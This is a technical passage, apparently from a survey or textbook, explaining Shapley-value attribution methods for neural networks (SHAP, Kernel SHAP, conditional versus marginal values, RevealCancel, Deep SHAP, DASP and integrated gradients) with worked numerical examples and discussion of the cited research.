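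In the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), removing one input at a time gives both inputs a score of 0. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, because each input produces the whole rise in y when it is added first, which happens in one of the two orders. The Shapley values are also equal at (3, 1), where the Rescale rule gives an uneven split.

The drawback is the number of coalitions, which doubles with every feature. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, and thirty have more than a billion.

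### Explanations as sums

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, treat an explanation as a model in its own right, simple enough to read at a glance. Its inputs are switches: zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Its output is a sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here φ₀ is the output with every feature absent, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that six existing methods produce explanations of this form. Three already used Shapley values, and the others were LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

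LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits the sum directly. It switches off random sets of words in a text or patches of an image and runs the model on each altered input. It then fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. The regression coefficients are the attributions.

With DeepLIFT, a feature has its actual value if its switch is 1 and its reference value if its switch is 0. Completeness guarantees that the sum equals the network's output when all the switches are 1 or all are 0. But DeepLIFT never runs the network on a mixture of actual and reference values, so the sum may not equal the output when only some switches are 1. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every reference activation fixed at zero. LRP fits the additive form less well because biases can absorb some of the relevance.

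### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: this is completeness under another name.
- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the input being explained gets an attribution of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's effect on the output grows or stays the same in every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall.

Their theorem is that only the Shapley values have all three properties. It rests on a 1985 result by Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two features with the same effect in every coalition must get the same attribution. The workshop paper *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) still included symmetry. They dropped it in 2017, arguing that consistency already implies it.

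That argument is wrong, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their counterexample adds the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a two-feature version. The output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both. If x₂ always comes first, x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 2. These scores have all three properties, but the Shapley values are 1.5 each. Van Batenburg also found an error in the printed formula. It combines the weights for coalitions without feature i with the differences for coalitions that contain it, so the scores may not add up to the output. The theorem holds once the formula is corrected and symmetry is restored.

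A method that gives different numbers from the Shapley values must therefore lack at least one of the four properties. The Rescale rule has local accuracy but lacks consistency. In the saturated network at (3, 1), the rule gives x₁ a score of 0.75. If the weight of x₂ grows from 1 to 3, so that y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − 3x₂), the score of x₁ falls to 0.5. Yet the effect of x₁ in every coalition is unchanged, because x₁ still adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second.

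It is debatable whether this is a fault. The Shapley values of a two-feature model depend only on four outputs, whereas the Rescale rule also depends on the size of each weighted input inside the network. A user who thinks an input deserves more credit for moving a unit closer to saturation has a reason to reject consistency. Other lists of axioms single out other methods, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that only integrated gradients satisfies one such list.

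The theorem also assumes that the value function v(S) is known for every coalition S, and fixes only how to divide the credit. A trained model doesn't provide v(S), because the model needs a number for every feature, including those outside S.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

Three value functions are in common use. Let x be the input, f the model, and X a random input from the data.

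The simplest uses a single reference x′, as in the ReLU example. Present features keep their actual values, and absent ones take their values from x′:

v(S) = f(present features from x, absent features from x′)

The marginal value function replaces x′ with a background distribution. It fills in the absent features from randomly chosen rows of data, without regard to the features that are present, and averages the outputs:

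v(S) = E[ f(present features from x, absent features from X) ]

The resulting Shapley values are the averages of the single-reference Shapley values over all the rows. Many papers call them interventional.

The conditional value function fills in only values that are plausible given the features that are present:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X agrees with x on the features in S ]

Suppose a model uses body mass index (BMI), and the coalition contains only a person's weight. The marginal version fills in BMIs from everyone in the data. The conditional version fills in BMIs only from people with that weight, so adding weight to the coalition changes the expected output even if the model never uses weight.

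Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they proposed two simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent, the marginal version gives the same result. If the model is also linear, a single reference with each feature at its mean is enough. Features are rarely independent in practice, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the conditional and marginal versions then give different Shapley values.

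*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how different they can be. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, the two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The table shows the attributions for the input (1, 1).

| | Conditional | Marginal | Single reference (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
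| v with no features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| v with x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v with x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The difference comes from the third row. Anyone who knows that x₂ is 1 also knows that x₁ is 1, so the conditional expectation of the output rises to 1, and x₂ gets half of the credit.

### The dispute between conditional and marginal values

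Janzing and colleagues think crediting x₂ is a mistake. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the world the data describe. To find the effect of one input, they would set it to a value and let the others vary as they normally do, which gives exactly the marginal expectation. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was the right definition, and researchers who try to improve SHAP by better estimating the conditional expectation are making it worse.

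Sundararajan and Najmi also warn that an auditor who sees a large attribution for a protected characteristic such as sex may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model used only three, but the conditional version gave all seven others nonzero attributions. Conditional values can also depend heavily on the estimation method. If no other row in the data shares any of a patient's exact measurements, any one of them identifies the patient, and a calculation from the raw data gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model.

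The argument for conditional values is that the marginal version mixes values from different rows. If features are correlated, this means running the model on inputs that could never occur, such as a handwritten digit with some of its pixels taken from another digit. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that the resulting explanations can be very wrong. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the model was never trained on such inputs, so its outputs on them may be meaningless.

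Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features had switched to the opposite value. A standard outlier detector identified every outlier, so a good explanation should give its five highest scores to those five features. The marginal version failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds when the noise was greatest. The conditional version made far fewer errors. The marginal calculation itself created outliers when it mixed a row of zeros with a row of ones.

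In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its average marginal attribution for sex was zero. The conditional attributions were similar for both networks. Zero is the right answer to whether the network responds to the entry for sex, but it is misleading about whether the predictions still carry information about sex through other features. Defenders of marginal values would find it harder to dismiss the outlier experiment, where the marginal scores often failed to pick out the features that made a row an outlier.

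Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) offer a compromise in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, arguing that marginal values suit questions about a particular model and conditional values suit questions about the world. In their first experiment, loan applicants want to lower their predicted risk of default. Setting features to their average values in the order of the marginal attributions lowered the risk much faster than following the order of the conditional ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because in the linear model they used, a feature's marginal attribution is its weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the prediction moves when the feature is set to its mean.

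Their other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional values spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40. But marginal values also spread the credit when the researchers trained a linear model that distributes weight across correlated genes. A user who wants to learn about the world rather than the model can therefore sometimes change the model instead of the value function.

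In practice, the marginal version has become more common. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that SHAP's originators later adopted it and that the most widely used software relies on it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the estimator for decision trees, also use it by default. However, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. A published "SHAP value" can therefore be either, and the two can differ. When Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model that did not use BMI, BMI had an attribution of zero in the marginal version but a nonzero one in the conditional version.

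### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's estimator for models of any kind. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs for different coalitions, but LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the weight of coalition S is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the regression has to match those two outputs exactly.

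In the ReLU example, the outputs for these two coalitions are 0 and 2, which means that φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 2. The coalitions with one feature have equal weights and outputs of 1 and 0, so the regression minimises

(1 − φ₁)² + (0 − φ₂)²

Substituting φ₂ = 2 − φ₁ puts the minimum at φ₁ = 1.5 and φ₂ = 0.5, the same values as before.

With many features, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the coalitions. The weights show which ones matter most. With 15 features, a coalition of one has more than 1,700 times the weight of a coalition of seven. The algorithm has three steps:

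1. Draw coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
2. For each coalition, take the present features from the input and the absent ones from a row of background data, run the model, and average the outputs over several rows.
3. Fit the regression to these averages, keeping the two exact constraints. The coefficients are the estimated attributions.

The rows in step 2 don't depend on which features are present, so Kernel SHAP estimates marginal values. Aas and colleagues changed this step to draw values that are plausible given the features that are present, so their R package, shapr, estimates conditional values.

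The older approach samples random orders of the features and estimates each feature's attribution separately, while Kernel SHAP uses every run of the model to estimate all the attributions. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs for the same accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three of 100. The choice of weights also mattered, since in the 2016 version of the test LIME's weights reversed the direction of some estimated effects in the ten-feature tree.

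### Do the scores match human judgement?

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT with explanations from people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. They assumed that a good explanation should agree with one from a person who understands the model.

In one study, 30 participants divided up a sickness score. The score was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, but 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both, the Shapley values are 1 each, because each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second. In the other study, 52 participants read about three men who earned a dollar for each question that the best of them answered correctly. The men had 5, 4 and 0 correct answers, so they earned $5, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In both studies, people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other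 methods.

These studies are weak evidence for using SHAP on a neural network. Both models had two or three inputs and a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and the paper reports only the most common answer, not how much answers varied. The story about the three men also involved dividing joint winnings, which is the problem Shapley devised his value to solve. The studies didn't test whether the scores help people understand a model they don't already understand.

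A much larger study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), has since tested whether Shapley values help people make decisions. In 3,735 reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged cases with the help of a model's risk score. Some cases came with no explanation and others with one of eight versions of the Shapley value. None of the versions reliably made decisions more accurate, but several made people more confident. Conditional values, for example, multiplied the odds of a more confident answer by about 1.6. Participants found explanations with an all-zero reference the most confusing. The study covered only tables of data such as loan applications and transactions, so the results may not carry over to images or text.

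## RevealCancel and Deep SHAP: approximating Shapley values in a backward pass

Kernel SHAP reruns the model for every coalition it samples, and Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain images of handwritten digits. DeepLIFT needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as a fast approximation of the Shapley values in which absent features take their reference values. The approximation's accuracy depends on the rule for passing scores back through each nonlinearity.

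### An input that the Rescale rule misses

A single ReLU is enough to compute the smaller of two positive numbers:

y = min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. The direct path from x₁ to y contributes 3 to x₁'s attribution and the path through the ReLU contributes −3, for a total of 0. The other input, x₂, gets 1, which is the whole output. Gradient×input and integrated gradients also give 0 and 1.

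Yet y would be 0 if either input were 0. Whichever input is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

The error comes from the path through the ReLU. Adding x₂ lowers the ReLU's output from 3 to 2 when x₁ is present, but has no effect when x₁ is absent, because the ReLU is then off. The Rescale rule gives x₂ a contribution of −1 to the ReLU's output, as if x₁ were always present.

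### The RevealCancel rule

RevealCancel takes both cases into account. It sorts the terms wᵢΔxᵢ of a unit's weighted sum by sign, and adds them up separately. Let Δz⁺ be the total of the positive terms, Δz⁻ the total of the negative ones, z⁰ the sum on the reference and f the nonlinearity. The unit's output h then changes by two amounts:

```
Δh⁺ = ½ · [ f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰) ]  +  ½ · [ f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) ]
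Δh⁻ = ½ · [ f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰) ]  +  ½ · [ f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) ]
```

Each line averages the effect of adding one total before the other and after it. These averages are the Shapley values of a game whose two players are the positive total and the negative total. They add up to Δh, so completeness holds. Every positive term has the multiplier Δh⁺/Δz⁺, and every negative term has Δh⁻/Δz⁻.

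In the minimum network, Δz⁺ is 3 and Δz⁻ is −1:

Δh⁺ = ½ · (3 − 0) + ½ · (2 − 0) = 2.5

Δh⁻ = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (2 − 3) = −0.5

The ReLU enters y with a weight of −1, so the attribution of x₁ is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and that of x₂ is also 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues show that each input always gets half of the smaller number.

The result is exact here because each total consists of a single input. The table shows three other units, all with a reference of zero.

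| Unit and input | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) at (2, 1, 1) | 2, 1, −1 | 1.67, 0.83, −0.5 | 1.83, 0.83, −0.67 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1) | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (1, 3) | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |

For the unit with three inputs, RevealCancel gets closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale does, but it doesn't match them because x₁ and x₂ share one multiplier. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), both contributions are positive, so the negative total is zero. This makes the two halves of the formula for Δh⁺ identical, and RevealCancel reduces to the Rescale rule. The same happens in the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), where both inputs lower the ReLU's sum. RevealCancel gives 0.75 and 0.25 there, although the Shapley values are equal.

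The last unit in the table outputs 0 on both the reference and the actual input, but RevealCancel still gives its inputs scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this a weakness. In a network that reads DNA, the units of the convolutional layers act as motif detectors, and the sum inside a detector that never fires may be noise. The Rescale rule passes nothing back through such a unit. They therefore preferred to use Rescale in the convolutional layers of their DNA network and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer.

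RevealCancel's scores nevertheless match the exact Shapley values here, which are also 0.5 and −0.5 because the unit would have output 1 if only x₁ had been present. A user who regards these scores as noise is objecting to the Shapley value itself, at least for hidden units like this one.

The backward pass also needs a special case for a unit whose positive and negative parts cancel. Normally, the sign of a unit's contribution determines whether the next layer counts it in the positive or the negative total. A contribution of exactly zero has no sign, so the rule assigns half of the weight to each total. Otherwise the unit would pass nothing back.

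### More groups and other ways to split them

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, treat Rescale and RevealCancel as versions of one rule. The rule splits the terms of the sum into k groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their terms. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. Using one group per input would give the unit's exact Shapley values, but the rule has to evaluate the nonlinearity for 2ᵏ combinations of groups, which means four evaluations for two groups and more than a million for twenty.

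An improvement that takes less computation is to keep two groups and move the boundary between them. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, tried a variant named RevealCancelMean, which, judging by its name, splits the terms at their mean instead of at zero. Such a split would correct the scores in the example with two positive inputs. At (2, 1) the terms are 2 and 1 and their mean is 1.5, so each input gets its own group and the scores become 1.5 and 0.5. The split would be exact for every ReLU with two inputs, because two unequal terms always end up in different groups, and two equal terms share the change equally, as their Shapley values do.

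A small test of the variant used the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), with a reference of zero and 100 random inputs with values between −1,000 and 1,000. RevealCancelMean came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel. The test does not show how the errors build up over many layers.

### How Deep SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee approached the problem from the other side. They thought DeepLIFT's rules intuitive but chosen by judgement, and wanted to derive the multipliers from Shapley values. Deep SHAP has four steps:

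1. Run the network on the reference and on the actual input, as DeepLIFT does.
2. Cut the network into small components, and compute the Shapley value of every input to each component. An absent input takes the value it has on the reference.
3. Divide each Shapley value φ by the input's difference-from-reference to get a multiplier, m = φ / Δx.
4. Combine the multipliers with DeepLIFT's chain rule, and multiply the result for each feature by the feature's own Δ.

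Deep SHAP is fast because common network components have simple Shapley values. Each term of a weighted sum adds the same amount in any order, and an activation function has only one input, so their Shapley values are the contributions given by DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules. For this reason, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) regarded Deep SHAP with a fixed reference of zero as equivalent to the Rescale rule, and left it out of their experiments in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*.

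Combining exact Shapley values for each component doesn't necessarily give exact values for the network. For example, take the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1). In its linear part, the inputs contribute 2 and 1 to the change in the sum z. In its ReLU, the whole output change of 2 is attributed to z. Both steps are exact, but chaining them gives the inputs 1.33 and 0.67 instead of their true Shapley values, 1.5 and 0.5. The next table shows the true Shapley calculation.

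| Feature added | Change in z | Change in output | Average slope of the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ second | 0 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ first | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ second | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's slope averages 0.75 over the two steps that add x₁, and 0.5 over the two that add x₂. Multiplying these by the contributions of 2 and 1 gives the exact Shapley values. Deep SHAP instead computes a single slope of 2/3 for the whole move from −1 to 2 and applies it to both inputs. More generally, as Ancona and colleagues note, the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values.

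The chained result is exact if each unit's slope is the same in all coalitions. This holds for any stack of linear layers, as Chen and colleagues proved in 2021, and for a ReLU network in which no unit switches on or off as features are added or removed. The result is also exact for a network that sums separate sub-networks with one feature each, because completeness then assigns each sub-network's entire change in output to its one feature.

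When Deep SHAP doesn't give exact Shapley values, it is a biased estimator, and more computation doesn't reduce its error. Kernel SHAP's estimates vary from run to run but approach the exact values as the number of samples grows. Deep SHAP returns the same numbers every time for a given set of references, so repeating it doesn't help measure the error.

The error depends on the size of the components. Deep SHAP normally splits the network between the weighted sum and the activation function, which makes each component's Shapley values easy to compute but ignores how the inputs interact in the nonlinearity. RevealCancel treats the sum and the activation as one component with two players. Treating the entire network as one component would remove the error, but would require computing the full Shapley formula.

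### Max pooling

Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which replace each small patch of activations with its largest value. The gradient at such a layer goes entirely to the largest activation, even if the second largest is almost as large. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) left open how to improve on this.

The Shapley values of a maximum are easy to find if all the inputs have the same reference value. For example, a patch might have activations 5, 4 and 0 and a reference of 0, the numbers in Lundberg and Lee's story of three men who share a prize. The first two activations both reach 4, so they share the first 4 units of the output and get 2 each. Only the first activation exceeds 4, so it also gets the last unit. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, and the multipliers of the first two activations are 3/5 and 2/4.

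This treatment also removes the jump that gradient×input produces when two activations are nearly tied. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.99), the Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495, and swapping the two inputs changes each value by only 0.01.

With a real reference, the activations in a patch usually differ, so the simple division no longer works. Lundberg and Lee's algorithm sorts the values and calculates how likely each input is to raise the maximum when the inputs are added in random order. For M inputs, this takes on the order of M² steps, compared with M · 2ᴹ for going through all coalitions. For a three-by-three patch, M² is 81 and M · 2ᴹ is 4,608. The multipliers stay between 0 and 1 because changing one input never changes the maximum by more than the input itself changed.

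### From the mean input to many references

The 2017 version of Deep SHAP used the average of the data as its only reference. That is enough for a linear model but not for a deep network, which is nonlinear.

The problem appears even with one feature. Let the model be ReLU(x − 1), let the background data contain the values 0 and 2, and let the actual input be 2, so the output is 1. The old version subtracts the model's output at the mean background value. That mean is 1, where the model outputs 0, so x gets an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1. The correct SHAP value subtracts the mean of the model's outputs on the background data. Those outputs are 0 and 1, so the SHAP value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

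In 2019, Chen and colleagues replaced the mean with a background distribution. They explain the input against each reference separately and then average the attributions. In the example, the reference 0 gives an attribution of 1 and the reference 2 gives 0, so the average is the correct 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues had already averaged over several shuffled DNA sequences as a practical measure, and Chen and colleagues proved that averaging is correct.

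The proof needs the marginal value function, which ignores the present features when it fills in the absent ones. Let D be the set of references, and let vᵣ(S) be the model's output when the features in S come from the input and the others from reference r. Let W(S) be the weight of coalition S in the Shapley formula. Then

```
φᵢ = Σ_S W(S) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
   = Σ_S W(S) · (1/|D|) · Σ_r [ vᵣ(S ∪ {i}) − vᵣ(S) ]
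   = (1/|D|) · Σ_r  Σ_S W(S) · [ vᵣ(S ∪ {i}) − vᵣ(S) ]
   = (1/|D|) · Σ_r  φᵢ(r)
```

The second line expresses v(S) as an average over the references. The third swaps the two sums, which is possible because W(S) does not depend on r. The inner sum is then the Shapley value for a single reference, so φᵢ is the average of these values.

The printed proof begins with conditional expectations and switches to marginal ones in its second line. The switch is necessary because, with the conditional value function, the rows that may fill in the absent features change from one coalition to the next, so the result can't be written as a single average over D. Deep SHAP therefore estimates marginal SHAP values, though it is not always described that way. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), which uses Deep SHAP to locate faulty neurons, follows the 2017 paper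 in presenting it as an approximation of conditional expectations.

The theorem also assumes that the values for each reference are exact, whereas Deep SHAP averages approximations. For example, in the minimum network at (3, 1), with any reference (r, r) where r is between 0 and 1, the Rescale rule gives x₁ an attribution of 0, but the Shapley value of x₁ is (1 − r)/2. Averaging over a thousand such references still gives 0. Using more references makes the background more representative, but it doesn't reduce the bias of the backward pass.

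Users of the SHAP software library supply the trained network, a background set and the input to explain. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025), which applies the library to recurrent networks, recommends drawing the background set at random from data separate from the inputs being explained, so that the two are not systematically correlated.

### Chains of different models

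Deep SHAP can also compute multipliers for components that aren't part of a neural network. For example, a company may use a network to turn raw data into a few scores and feed them to an ensemble of decision trees. Trees have no useful gradients, so ordinary backpropagation can't pass through them. Deep SHAP can, because TreeSHAP computes exact marginal SHAP values for trees.

The 2021 paper calls this the generalised rescale rule. The rule applies any attribution method that satisfies completeness to the last model in the chain, divides each score's attribution by the score's difference-from-reference, and multiplies the ratio by the attributions for the model that produced the score. Suppose a bank's tree model outputs 2 more for an applicant than for the reference, with 1.2 attributed to a credit score and 0.8 to income. The credit score is 60 points above its reference. In the network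 that computes the score, payment history contributes +80 points and the number of accounts contributes −20. Each point is worth 1.2/60 = 0.02, so payment history gets 1.6, the number of accounts gets −0.4 and income keeps its 0.8, which still add up to 2.

The rule works poorly when the intermediate score hardly differs from its reference. Suppose payment history adds 80 points and the number of accounts subtracts 79.9, leaving a difference of 0.1. If that difference crosses a threshold in the trees and raises their output by 1.2, the rule assigns 12 per point, and the two features get attributions of 960 and about −959. A ReLU never causes this because its multiplier cannot exceed 1, but the output of trees jumps at their thresholds. If the difference is exactly zero, the rule sets the ratio to zero, and features that cancel out get attributions of zero.

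Chen and colleagues tested such chains several times. In 2019 they fed the output of a recurrent network into boosted trees, using artificial data in which 60 features formed groups of three near-copies. They set all features to their means and restored them one by one, starting with the highest attributions. The model's performance recovered slightly faster with Deep SHAP's ranking than with the rankings from two sampling methods, including Kernel SHAP. The researchers suspected that noise in the sampled estimates explained part of the gap. In 2021 they joined an image network to boosted trees that recognise handwritten zeros. Deep SHAP was about ten times as fast as the sampling methods. When they replaced the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels, Deep SHAP did better than Kernel SHAP and LIME, and about as well as an older sampling method. These tests check whether the scores find features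 and pixels that matter to the model, but not how close the scores are to the exact Shapley values.

The rule also helps when different companies own the models. Chen and colleagues simulated a bank that uses a fraud score and a credit score from outside suppliers. A sampling method would need access to all three models. With the generalised rescale rule, the bank computes the attributions of the two scores and sends them to the suppliers, who divide them among their own features and return the results. No company has to reveal its model, but all three must use the same references.

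The last model in the chain can also be the loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The attributions then show which features made a prediction worse. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on later surveys, after changing body weight from kilograms to pounds in some of them. Among people who died, the loss attributions clearly showed the error, because the inflated weights had led to many wrong predictions. Among survivors, the attributions did not reveal it, because the model predicted lower mortality at higher weights and the change made its correct predictions more confident.

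Chen and colleagues recommend the method for debugging and for finding leads to study more closely. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest using a model that is interpretable from the start or running a method with stronger guarantees until it finishes.

### Estimators with less bias

Other estimators for neural networks have smaller errors but require more computation or impose more restrictions. Ancona and colleagues' Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) uses the fact that a Shapley value is an average over coalition sizes. For each size k, it estimates how much a feature adds on average to a random coalition of k other features.

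DASP approximates the expected output over these coalitions without sampling them. If k of N features are present and the rest are zero, a weighted sum in the first layer has mean k · μ and variance k · σ² · (N − k)/(N − 1), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the terms wᵢxᵢ. DASP treats the sum as normally distributed and passes its mean and variance through the network, using known formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output. It does this with and without a given feature, and the difference between the two expected outputs is that feature's contribution at coalition size k.

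For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), each feature has only one possible partner, so nothing is random and DASP returns the exact Shapley values, 1.5 and 0.5. In larger networks DASP has its own bias, because the sums are only roughly normal and it treats the units of a layer as independent even though they share inputs.

Ancona and colleagues compared DASP with exact or near-exact Shapley values on three networks. One predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough to run all 262,144 coalitions for each of 100 cases. The others classified DNA sequences and handwritten digits, and for these the researchers sampled until the values settled. Sampling for 50 digit images took about four hours and six million runs of the network. On all three networks, DASP came closer to the Shapley values than DeepLIFT, integrated gradients or removing one feature at a time. Sampling methods eventually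 became more accurate than DASP, but only after many more runs. DASP can also need many runs itself. When it includes every coalition size, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of features and exceeds 600,000 for a 784-pixel image. Using only some of the sizes reduces the number.

Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, change the network instead of the estimator. They build it from modules that each take only two to four features, so a module can compute its exact Shapley values from at most 16 coalitions. A shallow version adds up the outputs of many modules, and its attributions are exact because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. A deep version feeds the Shapley values of one layer into the next. It can learn more complex functions, but its attributions keep only completeness and missingness (a score of zero for absent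 features), for the same reason that chaining fails in Deep SHAP. Both versions produce the prediction and its explanation in one forward pass. However, the method can't explain an existing network, and the modules need roughly four times the computation of an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far Deep SHAP's results were from the exact Shapley values. On shallow networks trained to classify yeast proteins from eight features, its average error was 0.52, compared with 0.013 for Kernel SHAP with its smallest sample. The gap was much smaller on networks trained on breast cancer data, 0.058 compared with 0.022. The yeast error is large, but Wang and colleagues used networks of their own unusual design, and Deep SHAP may do better on ordinary ones. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues also concludes that DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP are more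 biased than DASP and Wang and colleagues' networks, but have the advantages of speed and of handling a wider range of layers.

*OperatorSHAP* (2026) estimates Shapley values for neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another. LeverageSHAP and TreeMSR, both from 2025, improve the sampling of coalitions and don't depend on the network's architecture. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that affects all of these estimators. Researchers have lacked exact values for realistic networks, so they have tested estimators mostly on toy networks or other kinds of model and know little about the errors on the networks people use.

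The algorithm computes guaranteed upper and lower limits for each marginal SHAP value, using a technique from neural network verification that bounds a network's output over a whole range of inputs. For x₁ in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), it first treats all coalitions as one group and lets x₂ range from 0 to 1. Adding x₁ then raises the output by between 1 and 2, so the Shapley value lies in that interval. Next, it splits the coalitions into those without x₂, where the increase is exactly 1, and those with x₂, where it is exactly 2. Each group has a weight of one half, so both limits become 1.5.

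With more features, the algorithm keeps splitting until the limits are as close as the user wants. It can stop splitting a group once the feature's effect is linear within it, so a fully linear model needs no splits. In the worst case, the number of groups still doubles with every feature. But Boetius and colleagues computed exact values for search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could handle, for both tabular and image data, and used these values to measure the errors of existing estimators.

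## Integrated and expected gradients: averaging gradients from a reference to the input

Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network over inputs between the reference and the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan of Google presented it in 2017, at the same conference as the main DeepLIFT paper. They wanted a method that handles saturation but, like the gradient, depends only on the function a network computes, not on how the network is built.

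### Gradients along a straight line

Let F be the network, x the input and x′ the reference. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. If the reference is a black image, the points in between are dimmed copies of the picture. The attribution of feature i is its difference-from-reference multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

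IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let u(α) be the network's output at point α. When α grows a little, each feature moves in proportion to its own difference-from-reference, and the chain rule adds up the effects:

```
u′(α)   =  Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) )

Σᵢ IGᵢ  =  ∫₀¹ u′(α) dα  =  u(1) − u(0)  =  F(x) − F(x′)
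```

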